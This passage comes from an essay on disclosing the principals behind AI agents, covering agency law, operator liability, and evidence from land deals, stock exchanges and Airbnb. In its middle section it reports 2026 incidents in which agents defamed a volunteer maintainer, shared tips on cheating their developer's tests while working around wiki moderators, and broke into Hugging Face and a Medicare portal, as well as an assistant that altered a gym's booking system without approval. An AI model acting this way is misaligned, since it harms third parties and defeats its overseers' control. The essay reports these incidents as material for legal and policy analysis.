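One argument for disclosure is that a broker may keep a client's name secret because he is personally liable. If software replaces him and nobody assumes that liability, the secrecy is no longer justified. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Shawn Bayern's observation that agency law's rules on the liability of agents "would have no place" where the law did not recognise algorithmic agents as persons. On this argument, a principal who wants the benefits of a contract made by software should have to give its name.

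This is a strong objection to leaving the law as it is. Defenders of the present rules rely on protection that came from the broker, so they cannot use it to justify applying those rules where there is no broker. The manufacturer still owes the price, but that is little help if the workshop cannot find out that the manufacturer was the buyer.

However, the lack of somebody to sue does not show that the seller must have the name before the deal. A name held in escrow can identify that person later, and a bank guarantee can make finding them unnecessary. In the shafts example, the workshop even got more money with escrow than with naming. The case for naming in advance has to rest on what the seller would do with the name, such as refuse credit, and that reason applies to human agents as well.

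There is not always a defendant worth suing when the agent is human, either. The man who took CSX's railcars used the name of a defunct company, and TPT Shipping was insolvent when the vessels' operator needed it. Software makes this problem worse because setting up another email account and agent costs almost nothing, while a swindler who collects railcars has to appear in person.

A naming rule would not stop the person who opened the email account with a prepaid card and a false name from putting a false name on the order. The rule helps against such a buyer only if sellers refuse orders without a name they can check. If the workshop does that, it protects itself, and the legal duty adds little beyond making such refusals more common.

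### Making the operator or provider liable by default

Another solution is to make whoever runs the AI agent a party to the contract, unless the agent named a principal who had in fact authorised the deal. The consultancy could then keep the manufacturer's name secret, but it would owe the $40,000, so it would have the same reasons as a human broker to check its client's finances or give the name.

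No one appears to have proposed exactly this rule for AI agents, though several writers come close. *Agents Aren't Agents* imagines a literary agency, LitAI, whose software pitches new authors' books to publishers. The software cannot be the author's agent because it is not a legal person, and it cannot be LitAI's sub-agent because it cannot be liable to the author. The paper concludes that the only plausible option is to treat LitAI as the agent, with full responsibility for what the software does. But this argument is mainly about protecting the author, who is the principal, rather than the publishers, who are the counterparties.

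In *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, Stern and Greenwood warn companies that offer AI shopping agents that a court might treat these companies as their customers' legal agents. They add that another company could take on that role as a business, much as a "merchant of record" accepts some of the liability for goods that other firms make or sell. Their concern is providers' risks rather than sellers' rights. But if a court did treat a provider as the customer's agent, the Restatement's ordinary rule would make the provider liable whenever its software hid the customer's name, without any new legislation. A provider could resist by showing that it only supplied a tool and never agreed to act for anyone.

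The operator seems the better choice to hold liable by default. It decides what the agent may buy and for whom, and it can switch the agent off. Kolt suggests allocating liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. The operator is usually best placed to prevent harm, while a large provider usually has the most resources to put it right. Kolt also quotes a warning that ordinary agency law could reward operators for failing to control their programs, because a principal with less control over an agent is less likely to be liable for its wrongs. Making the operator liable by default, however closely it supervises the agent, avoids this.

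It also avoids a difficulty that Cheong and colleagues find in treating an AI agent like an employee. An employer is liable for wrongs within the scope of the employment, and courts decide that partly by asking whether the employee was pursuing personal aims. Software has no personal aims, so the question makes little sense for an AI agent. They suggest dividing duties among the companies involved, with strict liability for certain kinds of harm and presumptions against whichever company holds the evidence. Those proposals fit injuries better than unpaid bills, since a contract needs a definite party who owes the price.

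Making the provider liable would be a much bigger change. Suppose the provider charges each customer $30 a month, and the average customer places $40,000 of orders a year on credit without giving a name. If 1 per cent of that goes unpaid and the provider cannot recover it, the provider pays out $400 a year for a customer who pays it $360. It would have to raise its price, stop unnamed customers from buying on credit or guarantee only small orders. Any of these might be sensible, but the provider would in effect be taking on credit risk as a bank does. DeMott's comparison of software to a typewriter also counts against making the provider liable, since nobody expects a typewriter company to pay for what its customers order by letter.

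The Principles of European Contract Law have a milder rule for agents who promise to name their principals later. Under an equivalent rule for software, the workshop could ask the consultancy for its client's name when the bill fell due. The consultancy would owe the $40,000 only if it failed to name, within a reasonable time, a client who had really authorised the order. This would place almost no burden on an honest operator, but it would protect the workshop less, because the consultancy could escape liability by naming an insolvent manufacturer after the shafts were finished.

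Neither version works if the workshop cannot find the operator. A fraudster who runs an agent on a rented server is already liable as the buyer, so a default rule adds nothing to the claim against him. An operator could also be a company with no money. The rule would have to require the operator's verified name on the order, or at least in a registry that an unpaid seller can use. That would restore the old bargain for a principal that hires a solvent firm to do its buying, since only the firm would have to be named. A manufacturer that runs its own agent is both operator and principal, so naming the operator would also tell the workshop who was buying.

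## What happened when AI agents acted without a known operator

A rule that makes operators liable helps only those who can find the operator, and very few public cases show how hard that is. In four incidents from 2026, an AI agent attacked a person or intruded on a website, and those affected did not know who was running the agent. In a fifth case, Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity, Amazon knew who the customer was but could not see that software was doing the shopping. None of the five cases involved an unpaid bill, so they test the four views only indirectly.

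The sample is also skewed. OpenAI was running the agents in three of the four incidents, and it has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Cases in which nobody learns anything about the operator are less likely to become public.

| Incident | What the affected party knew at first | How the operator came to light | Time taken |
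|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a matplotlib maintainer | An AI agent had written it | The operator came forward without giving a name | About six days |
| Takeover of DseWiki | Many of the accounts had names that mentioned OpenAI | Outside researchers found traces, and OpenAI confirmed it after a press report | Two to three months after moderators began deleting pages |
| Breach of Hugging Face | The attacker was an AI agent | The two companies compared evidence | Seven days after the intrusion ended |
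| Breach of a Medicare portal | Nothing | OpenAI searched its own records and emailed the agency | 83 days |

### An attack on a volunteer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun on the code-sharing site GitHub proposed a small change to make matplotlib faster. Willison (2026) writes that the code was clearly AI-generated and the account's profile had the crab and lobster emoji typical of OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents. Shambaugh rejected the change. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, then researched him and published a 1,100-word post attacking his character.

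Shambaugh explains in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that knowing the author was software let him rule out an obsessive human who might want to hurt him physically. But he still did not know whom to ask to take the post down. The agent wrote that "MJ" had deployed it, but MJ was its own name. With another programmer's help, Shambaugh reconstructed the agent's activity on GitHub and found that it had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. This was good evidence that no human was typing, but it did not show who had started the program.

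Nobody ever found the operator. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that someone came forward anonymously about six days after the attack and called the project a "social experiment". This person said they had wanted to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software, had mostly sent it messages of five to ten words, and had neither ordered the attack nor read it before it went out. Shambaugh could not verify any of this. In a later post on The Shamblog, he gives a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without direction, 20 per cent that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5 per cent that a human was posing as an AI. He found clues to the operator's location but chose not to publish them.

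The operator had also made the agent hard to trace. It ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several companies so that none of them saw everything it did. Splitting the record this way would have hampered the tracing method of Chocron and colleagues. The company whose model wrote the attack could still have identified the paying account, but that would have helped Shambaugh only if the account was in the operator's real name.

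A rule requiring only that agents disclose they are AI would have changed nothing, since Shambaugh already knew the agent was an AI. A duty to put the operator's name on every post might have prevented the attack, because people have good reason to read a post before it appears under their name. But someone running a social experiment from a sealed-off machine might have ignored that duty. A stronger rule would require GitHub to refuse accounts to agents without a registered operator. This operator said they meant no harm, so they might well have registered if that was the only way to take part.

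Identity escrow would have suited this case well. The operator could have contributed code anonymously, and Shambaugh could have asked a court for the name, as other victims of anonymous defamation do. After the operator came forward, Shambaugh asked them to shut the agent down, and the GitHub account soon became inactive. He may not have needed the name for this, since a registry that forwarded messages to operators could have let him make that request on the first day.

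Shambaugh wants rules on identifying agents, tracing their owners and holding operators liable, and wants platforms to be required to enforce them. He notes that safety filters at the large AI companies don't cover open models that people run on their own computers. A registration rule enforced by GitHub would also cover agents running on those models when they post there.

### Accounts named after OpenAI

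For about two months, AI agents used DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language wiki about programming, as a message board for tips on cheating in tests that OpenAI had set them. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) relies on a report by the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers. The collective counted more than 15,000 edits by the agents and found that roughly half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as OpenAIResearcher. These names gave the wiki's moderators a clue to who was behind the agents.

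Those names were accurate, but anyone can open an account called OpenAIResearcher. The researchers had better evidence, because the edits stopped abruptly after visitors linked to known OpenAI web addresses had looked at the site. This suggested that OpenAI's staff had noticed the agents and shut them down. The moderators had begun deleting the agents' pages in June, but OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, which was by early September. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about the incident for weeks.

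This shows the risk of any naming rule that lets an agent give a name nobody can check. If the agents had signed their edits with a key published by OpenAI, the moderators could have known within minutes whom to contact. But the agents were already trying to get around the moderators, and one posted a workaround on a backup page when the deletions began. They would probably have left off the signature unless the wiki had refused unsigned edits.

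The case also shows that correctly identifying an operator does not by itself make it respond. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, said the transparency laws that American states and Congress had passed by September would not have covered these events. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report about the wiki but would not say when.

### The breach of Hugging Face

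Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 that an intruder had entered part of its systems. The company ran its own AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 events, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the whole attack to an autonomous AI agent system. Hugging Face did not know which model the attacker had used, but suspected either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an open model without any. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

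The operator turned out to be OpenAI, one of Hugging Face's customers. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July only to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected. On 19 July an internal alert led OpenAI to investigate agents it was testing for hacking skills. The next day its staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had saved, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account that OpenAI had linked to its agents. OpenAI announced the connection on 21 July.

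OpenAI and Hugging Face matched their evidence within four days of Hugging Face's announcement. They were fast because Hugging Face had published what happened, and because OpenAI investigated its own agents and then told the victim. A criminal running an open model on rented computers would not have told Hugging Face who was responsible.

This account comes largely from OpenAI, which had an interest in how the story was told. OpenAI brought in three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, but it set the terms of their review. Nolan reports that they had a few days at OpenAI's offices and that the review's scope was roughly the week of the breach.

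An agent ID would hardly have helped Hugging Face. Intruders do not present IDs, and nobody would have issued these agents one for dealing with outsiders, because they were supposed to be cut off from the open internet. OpenAI could in theory have labelled all traffic leaving its test machines, whether or not the agents cooperated. But some of the traffic went through other companies' services, where the label could easily have been lost.

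OpenAI's own knowledge of who ran the agents was not enough to stop them either. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by agents in the same kind of test. The staff on call traced the activity to the test and advised that there was no need to halt it. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Congress reacted with a proposal about control rather than identity. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on 23 July, would require large developers to be able to throttle their systems, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

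### The breach of the Medicare portal

Unlike Hugging Face, Services Australia, which runs the country's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, did not know that someone had broken in. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November. Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got into a portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved public and non-public data.

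OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, made it public on 24 September. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes him as saying that the agent was not believed to have reached personal information.

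At a parliamentary inquiry in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. He said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, but that it should have told those affected much sooner, even with partial information.

A duty to name the principal would not have helped here, because the agent dealt with no one it could have told. An identifier in the portal's logs would have pointed to OpenAI, but only for someone who had a reason to read them. Requiring the operator to report the incident would have helped more. The EU's AI Act already requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days. A similar deadline running from 12 August would have required OpenAI to report by 27 August, two weeks before it wrote to Services Australia.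 Reports under the Act go to the EU's AI Office, however, so an Australian version would also have to require a report to the victim.

Australia's government is considering mandatory reporting of security incidents involving AI. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic both told the inquiry they would welcome such a requirement. The day and a half lost in the public inbox also suggests that operators and public agencies need to know in advance whom to contact.

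### Acts that nobody ordered

Nobody at OpenAI had told its agents to break into Hugging Face or the Medicare portal. This makes it hard to apply a rule like the one in the European Commission's guidelines, under which an agent should disclose the person on whose behalf it is acting. The agents were working on tasks OpenAI had set, so in a loose sense they were acting for OpenAI. But OpenAI did not want the break-ins, which spoiled the tests it was trying to run, and it could have argued that the agents had acted on nobody's behalf.

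A duty to identify the operator avoids that argument, because OpenAI was running the agents whether or not it approved of what they did. Likewise, Shambaugh thinks the operator in the matplotlib attack probably did not order the post, but that person had started the agent and could switch it off. When an agent harms strangers, it is therefore better to ask who runs it than whom it is acting for. A seller extending credit still needs to know whom the agent is acting for, since a consultancy may be operating it for a separate buyer.

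The older wording does fit some acts that nobody ordered. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cybersecurity agency, describes an AI assistant that changed a gym's booking system so that its user could reserve classes outside the permitted period. The assistant also took another customer off a waiting list and could not undo this. The user had not approved these steps but stood to gain from them, so the assistant was plainly acting on the user's behalf. The gym could presumably look up which member the bookings were for, but knowing the user's name would not have restored the other customer's place. For that, the gym would have needed to notice the change and reverse it.

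### Amazon v Perplexity: a known customer and a hidden agent

Amazon's complaint against Perplexity concerns purchases made through customers' Amazon accounts, so Amazon already had an account for each buyer. Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, whose AI assistant can search for products and buy them while the customer is logged in to Amazon. Amazon's terms bar AI agents from pages that need a login and require them to identify themselves. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), Amazon alleged that the assistant did not identify itself and that Amazon could not tell its activity from a human's.

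The assistant could have identified itself through its user-agent string, a line of text that tells a website which browser or other program is contacting it. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not authorise AI products in its store. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law.

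On 9 March 2026 a federal district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is pending. It found that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission, even if customers had let the assistant into their accounts. Perplexity appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order. Perplexity argued that an agent a customer sends to shop at Amazon acts no differently from a person using a web browser, according to Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026).

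The appeals court set the injunction aside on 4 August. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) says it was the first federal appeals court to rule on how the hacking law applies to AI agents. The judges thought Amazon was unlikely to win because the customer, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. According to a passage of the opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots on the customer's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next, so it depends on both the customer and Perplexity.

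This is close to DeMott's view that a program is its user's instrument. The ruling might not extend to an agent that runs entirely on the provider's computers, and Retail Insight Network notes that the court limited its decision to the facts then before it. According to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, Amazon said it disagreed and was considering its next steps. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents* reports that the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws.

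The ruling concerns who "accesses" a computer under two hacking laws. It does not give agents a right to conceal themselves, and it leaves open whether Amazon could enforce its identification rule another way, such as by closing the accounts of customers who break its terms.

Amazon has a weak case for disclosure if the purpose is to have someone to hold responsible, because it already knows whose account placed the order and would learn nothing new from the principal's name. It has a better case if a shop may decide which software to admit, because it cannot apply a rule about agents without recognising them. Perplexity's best reply is that a customer who may shop at Amazon should be free to choose the tool, and that Amazon wanted the tool labelled so that it could keep it out.

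*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues for a compromise in which agents should normally be allowed to do whatever their users may do online, but should have to tell platforms what they are and who authorised them. Where a person could have visited a site anonymously, the agent would only have to show that somebody had authorised it. This is a fair exchange, but it depends on platforms giving agents that access. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the AI AGENT Act, the Senate bill that would register providers, also combines standards for verifying an agent's identity with rules on access for different sectors.

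### How often agents identify themselves

Perplexity's choice was not unusual. Staufer and colleagues surveyed 30 agents as they were in 2025 and found that 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Platforms sold to businesses generally left disclosure to the customer. Only seven agents published both a stable user-agent string and the network addresses they used, which a website needs in order to check where a request came from. Requests from many of the others were hard to distinguish from ordinary traffic.

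An agent that identifies itself may also lose access to websites. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) compared what websites served to visitors that declared themselves AI agents with what they served to ordinary browsers. It used fifteen declared identities and covered the most popular sites and a sample of less-visited ones. About one site in five refused the declared agents. Most of these refusals did not appear in any published policy, and they disappeared when the same agent claimed to be a browser. On most of the affected pages, the refusal changed what the agent told its user.

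Suppose the dairy-equipment manufacturer's agent visits forty suppliers' websites for quotes, and those sites behave like the ones in the study. It would lose about eight suppliers by saying it is an AI agent, and could get most of them back by lying. An honest manufacturer might accept that loss, but it would be competing with others that do not. A universal disclosure duty would remove the advantage of lying only if sites could detect the liars. A few intermediaries that screen traffic for many websites made the refusals, relying on a name they could not verify.

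ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 agents in the survey by Staufer and colleagues to sign its requests cryptographically. A website can check the signature against a key OpenAI has published, so another program cannot easily pass itself off as ChatGPT Agent. But the signature doesn't identify the customer. If the manufacturer and one of the workshop's reliable customers both ordered impellers through ChatGPT Agent, the workshop could not tell from the signatures who had placed which order.

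## What names change in a deal: evidence from prices, trading and discrimination

If the workshop could read the buyer's name from an agent's signature, it could refuse the manufacturer credit and avoid a real loss. It could also charge a rich buyer more, which only moves money between the two sides, or turn someone away because of race or religion. The cases so far concern AI agents or the law, and show little about which of these things sellers actually do. Land deals, stock exchanges and a home-rental site provide better evidence, because buyers in each have traded both with and without disclosing their names.

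### Buying land in secret

In the mid-1960s, The Walt Disney Company assigned seven officials to secretly buy land in central Florida. By its own account, it bought more than 27,440 acres for less than $5.5 million, an average of less than $200 an acre. *Disney Selling 2086 Prime Acres for 24 Cents per SF* (2002), a trade-press article based on county records, counts 100 private sellers and gives about the same average price. On 24 October 1965, the Orlando Sentinel revealed that Disney was the buyer. Shortly after the official announcement, a nearby acre sold for $131,000.

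That is more than 650 times the earlier average, but much of the increase did not come from bargaining. An acre next to a future theme park could be used for a motel, so it is worth more to any buyer, not just Disney. The company mentions only this one sale, which may have been extreme. Secrecy very probably saved Disney money, but we can't tell from these figures how much.

Harvard did the same in Allston, a district of Boston. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard's New Acreage* reports that the university bought 52 acres there from 1988 onwards through a property firm, the Beal Companies. The 14 parcels cost $88 million, or about $1.7 million an acre. Harvard told the city about the purchases in June 1997 and explained that it had wanted to pay fair market value. Sellers often ask for more when the buyer is an institution or is assembling a site, and both were true of Harvard.

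In 2000 Harvard bought more land in Allston under its own name. The Harvard Crimson's *University Wins Land Auction With $151M* reports that it bid $151.75 million for 48 acres, or about $3.2 million an acre. Harvard Magazine's *Allston Expansion* cites a newspaper report that this was twice some estimates of the land's market value. The difference from the earlier price does not show how much being known added, because the second sale was a blind auction. Harvard chose its own bid, and the seller could not raise its price on learning that Harvard was interested. Land prices may also have changed in the several years between the sales.

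Much of the anger in 1997 came from people who were not selling anything. Boston's mayor accused Harvard of "total arrogance", and officials worried about losing property tax. Some observers thought the purchases belonged in the master plan for the university's nearby campus, since the city uses such plans to protect neighbourhoods from expanding institutions. The Harvard Crimson's *Community Responds Angrily to Purchases* describes a meeting that about 175 residents attended. In 2022 a resident of neighbouring Brighton told the paper that the purchases had "sowed a lot of distrust". If Harvard had been required to name itself only to each seller, these people would have found out only through gossip, so they needed it to tell the planning authority.

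### The last of ten plots

Suppose a developer needs ten adjoining plots that are worth $100,000 each on their own but $2 million together. The developer quietly buys nine for $900,000, and then the tenth owner finds out who is buying and why.

Adding her plot raises the value of the developer's land from $900,000 to $2 million, so she can ask for up to $1.1 million. If the two split the gain evenly, she gets $600,000, and the developer's profit falls from $1 million to $500,000. The development still goes ahead, so her discovery has only moved $500,000 from the developer to her.

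Telling all ten owners from the start can do more harm, because each would like to be the last to sell. If each holds out for $250,000, the developer would have to pay $2.5 million for land worth $2 million, and would give up. The owners would keep their plots, and nobody would get the extra $1 million.

Secrecy avoids that outcome, but it also lets the developer keep the whole gain. A developer who bought openly at $150,000 a plot would still make $500,000, and the owners would share the other $500,000. Some people would think that fairer. The economic case for hiding the buyer therefore depends on how often open bargaining would fail, which we can't learn from Disney's or Harvard's purchases.

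The tenth owner also doesn't strictly need the name, since she could ask for just as much if she learned only that one client had bought the other nine plots. The name matters here because sellers can use it to work out the buyer's plan, as they would have with Disney's, and how much the buyer can afford.

### Exchanges that hid their traders' names

Stock exchanges allow a much cleaner test, because several have started or stopped showing names on a known date. Researchers usually measure the effect on the bid-ask spread, the gap between the lowest price any seller is asking for a share and the highest price any buyer is offering. A person who buys at €10.10 and immediately sells at €10.00 loses the ten-cent spread, so a narrower spread makes trading cheaper.

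Until 23 April 2001, brokers in Paris could see which broker had placed each order waiting on the exchange. *Does Anonymity Matter in Electronic Limit Order Markets?* (Foucault, Moinas and Theissen, 2007) examines what happened when the exchange hid this information. In the paper's model, some brokers know when a price is about to jump and make cautious offers. Others see who is being cautious and copy them, so an informed broker sometimes bluffs to scare off competitors. Hiding names makes the bluff less effective. The model predicts narrower spreads if few brokers are informed and wider ones if many are.

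Foucault and colleagues found in a 2005 draft that the average spread on 39 large Paris stocks fell from €0.177 to €0.146 within weeks of the exchange hiding names. After allowing for changes in share prices, volatility and trading volume, they estimated that anonymity narrowed spreads by about €0.02. But they had no comparison group of stocks that kept the names, and the exchange changed a few smaller rules on the same day.

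The London Stock Exchange made the change that most resembles withholding a buyer's name from a seller. It already hid names before a trade, and only the two brokers involved learned each other's identity afterwards. In February 2001 it introduced a clearing house between them, which stopped the brokers from learning each other's identity at all. Friederich and Payne (2014), in *Trading anonymity and order anticipation*, compared 134 stocks over the six months before and after the change. Spreads fell by around 20 per cent, while spreads on similar stocks whose rules had not changed showed no such fall.

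Friederich and Payne attribute this to traders who guess what a large investor will do next. Suppose a pension fund wants a million shares and buys them 10,000 at a time. A trader who sells the fund its first lot and learns its broker's name can guess that more orders are coming, and raise the price. The evidence fits this explanation. The five most active brokers in a stock took part in over half of its trades on average, and spreads narrowed most in stocks where a few brokers dominated trading. The largest traders were the only ones whose costs fell.

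The biggest effect comes from Oslo, where from June 2008 to April 2010 the exchange hid names for the 25 stocks with the highest past trading volume. Meling (2021), in *Anonymous Trading in Equities*, compared stocks that had just made the list with stocks that had just missed it. The two groups should otherwise have been very similar. Spreads were 40 per cent lower for the anonymous stocks, and trading volume was more than 50 per cent higher.

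However, according to a footnote in Meling's 2017 working paper, the buyer and seller in each trade still learned each other's names. The rest of the market couldn't see the names until the end of the day. The Oslo case is therefore good evidence against publishing names to everyone, but it doesn't show whether counterparties should be told.

Dennis and Sandås (2019), in *Does Trading Anonymously Enhance Liquidity?*, studied stocks that switched to anonymous trading and returned to named trading a year later. Trading conditions improved after the first change and worsened after the second, which makes a coincidence less likely.

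Other studies found different results. Majois (2008), in *Anonymity in a Limit-Order Market*, ran a laboratory market in which some traders saw names and others did not, and found no difference in spreads, pricing errors or profits. Majois also describes Waisburd's study of 27 Paris stocks that moved between a category with names and one without. Trading was cheaper with names, perhaps because names helped brokers manage the shares they held.

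| Study | Who could not see the names | Comparison | Spreads without names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, Foucault and colleagues | Other brokers, before a trade | 39 stocks before and after the change | 17.5% lower |
| London, Friederich and Payne | The two sides of a trade, afterwards | 134 stocks before and after, with a comparison group | About 20% lower |
| Oslo, Meling | Everyone except the two sides, until the day's end | Stocks just above and just below a cut-off | 40% lower |
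| Paris, Waisburd | Traders, after a trade | 27 stocks that changed category | Higher |

Hiding names can also hurt people who would benefit from being known. Majois reports Theissen's finding that a dealer on the Frankfurt exchange gave better prices to traders he thought had no special information. Being known similarly helps the workshop's reliable customers, because a seller who recognises them will give them credit.

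The manufacturer could be harmed in the same way as the pension fund. If it needs 2,000 impellers and orders them in lots of 200, a workshop that recognises it after the first order can charge more for the rest. But the London study supports hiding the manufacturer's name only where payment is certain, because an insurance scheme protected the traders in that study against default even before the clearing house arrived. The workshop is selling on credit and has no such protection.

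### The American ban on revealing names after a trade

The United States has gone further and banned trading platforms from revealing names in part of the market for swaps, which are agreements between two parties to exchange payments over time. For example, one party might pay a fixed interest rate while the other pays a rate that follows the market. Some platforms had matched traders anonymously and then told each who the other was, a practice known as post-trade name give-up.

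The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these platforms, banned the practice in July 2020 for swaps that traders match anonymously and intend to send straight to a clearing house. The clearing house becomes the counterparty of both sides, so neither has to worry about whether the other can pay.

Without that worry, the name was useful mainly for purposes the regulator disliked. The CFTC's *Post-Trade Name Give-Up on Swap Execution Facilities* (2020) describes investors who stayed away from these platforms because a name could reveal their positions and plans. Citadel Securities, a trading firm, told the regulator that when it began competing with established dealers, some of them asked platforms to cancel completed trades after learning that Citadel was on the other side. The law requires platforms to give traders impartial access, and the CFTC concluded that dealers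 could use names to defeat that requirement.

Several banks objected that names helped dealers avoid speculators, whose trades tend to move prices against the dealer, and trade with other dealers who only wanted to reduce their risk. JPMorgan predicted that dealers would trade less on the platforms without this information. An industry group added that dealers could offer a client a better price if they knew the client wasn't also competing with them elsewhere. The CFTC replied that it had seen no convincing evidence that trading would shrink, and that impartial access was supposed to stop dealers from keeping out unwelcome competitors.

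The banks' point about prices deserves more weight than the CFTC gave it, because the Frankfurt study found a similar benefit. The CFTC also relied on several studies of stock exchanges, including a draft of Meling's. That study is weak support for this rule, because buyers and sellers in Oslo still learned each other's names. The London study, which the CFTC also cited, fits the rule much better.

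Neither side's prediction came true at first. *Anonymous Trading on SEFs* (2020), a blog post by the data company Clarus, found little effect on weekly trading volumes. Investors had not rushed to the platforms, and dealers had not left. But the rule then covered only some swaps, and volumes do not show whether prices improved.

The ban does not apply to swaps without a clearing house. A company that agrees to a ten-year swap directly with another company may lose six years of payments if the other fails in the fourth year. The CFTC's *Post-Trade Name Give-Up on Swap Execution Facilities* (2019), the proposal that preceded the rule, explains that traders in such swaps need the name to check the other side's credit and manage payments. The final rule also exempts packages that combine a cleared swap with something uncleared, because naming the counterparty to one part reveals who is behind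 the other.

The authorities can still find out who made an anonymous trade. The CFTC's *Certain Swap Data Repository and Data Reporting Requirements* (2020) explains that American law requires every swap, cleared or not, to be reported to a data repository. Repositories must give the regulator direct electronic access, as set out in the CFTC's *Swap Data Repositories* (2011). Under the current regulations, published in the eCFR, each party has a unique code called a legal entity identifier. Under a rule the CFTC adopted in 2014, neither side of an anonymous cleared swap may use the repository to look up the other.

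In this working example, the principal is traceable but unnamed, and a guarantor covers unpaid debts. The arrangement depends on standardised contracts, a clearing house and compulsory records. An emailed order for impellers on thirty days' credit has none of these. It resembles an uncleared swap, for which the CFTC lets traders learn their counterparty's name.

### Guests' names on Airbnb

A name can also suggest a person's race. In *Racial Discrimination in the Sharing Economy*, Edelman, Luca and Svirsky (2017) sent Airbnb hosts in five American cities about 6,400 booking requests from invented guests whose profiles differed only by name. Hosts accepted about 50 per cent of requests from guests with distinctively white names and 42 per cent from those with distinctively Black names. Hosts could not tell from the names whether a guest would pay or look after the home.

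In 2018 Airbnb stopped showing hosts a guest's photograph before they accepted a booking, but it still showed the first name, which the experiment had varied. In 2022, after a lawsuit and only for guests who lived in Oregon, it began replacing the first name with an initial until the host confirmed the booking.

Reviews may be another way to reduce discrimination. In an experiment reported in *Reducing Discrimination with Reviews in the Sharing Economy*, Cui, Li and Zhang (2020) found that hosts accepted guests with Black-sounding names 19.2 percentage points less often than guests with white-sounding names when neither had reviews. The difference was not statistically significant when each guest had one positive review. The experiment did not test Airbnb's changes, but it suggests that some hosts used names to guess how guests would behave because they lacked better information.

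Requiring AI agents to open every conversation with their user's full name would give hosts, landlords and sellers the same opportunity to discriminate. The risk is greatest for private individuals, since people can infer little about anyone's race from a company name such as "Northfield Dairy Equipment Ltd". For a room that the guest pays for in advance, the platform could check the guest's identity, show the host a record of past stays, and release the name once the host had accepted. The host would still know whom to complain about if the guest caused damage.

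That timing does not suit a sale on credit, because the workshop has to judge the risk before it agrees. A payment record under a pseudonym such as K7 could serve the same purpose as the guest's reviews.

### Knowing that the caller is a machine

The best-known experiment on disclosure by AI systems tested the effect of revealing that a caller is a machine, not whom it acts for. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo and colleagues (2019) studied sales calls made by humans or chatbots to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. Chatbots that did not reveal what they were sold as well as skilled workers. When a chatbot disclosed at the start that it was a machine, purchases fell by almost 80 per cent.

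This shows that some people buy less when they know they are talking to software, or at least did when the technology was new to them. It cannot show how they would respond to learning the name of a hidden principal, because the calls were about one company's loans whether or not the chatbot said it was a chatbot. The chatbots were also dealing with buyers, whereas the manufacturer's agent deals with sellers, who have different fears.

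A useful experiment would send sellers identical orders from an AI agent and vary only what they learned about the buyer. Some sellers would learn nothing, some the buyer's name, some a payment record without a name, and some only how much the buyer could spend. If sellers offered credit as often after seeing the payment record as after seeing the name, the name would add little to decisions about credit. If sellers who knew the budget quoted $115,000 for impellers that they offered other buyers for $100,000, disclosure would mostly transfer money from the buyer to the seller. The experiment should include sellers that use their own AI models, because a model may respond to a name or a budget differently than the workshop's owner would.

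### When a seller really needs the name

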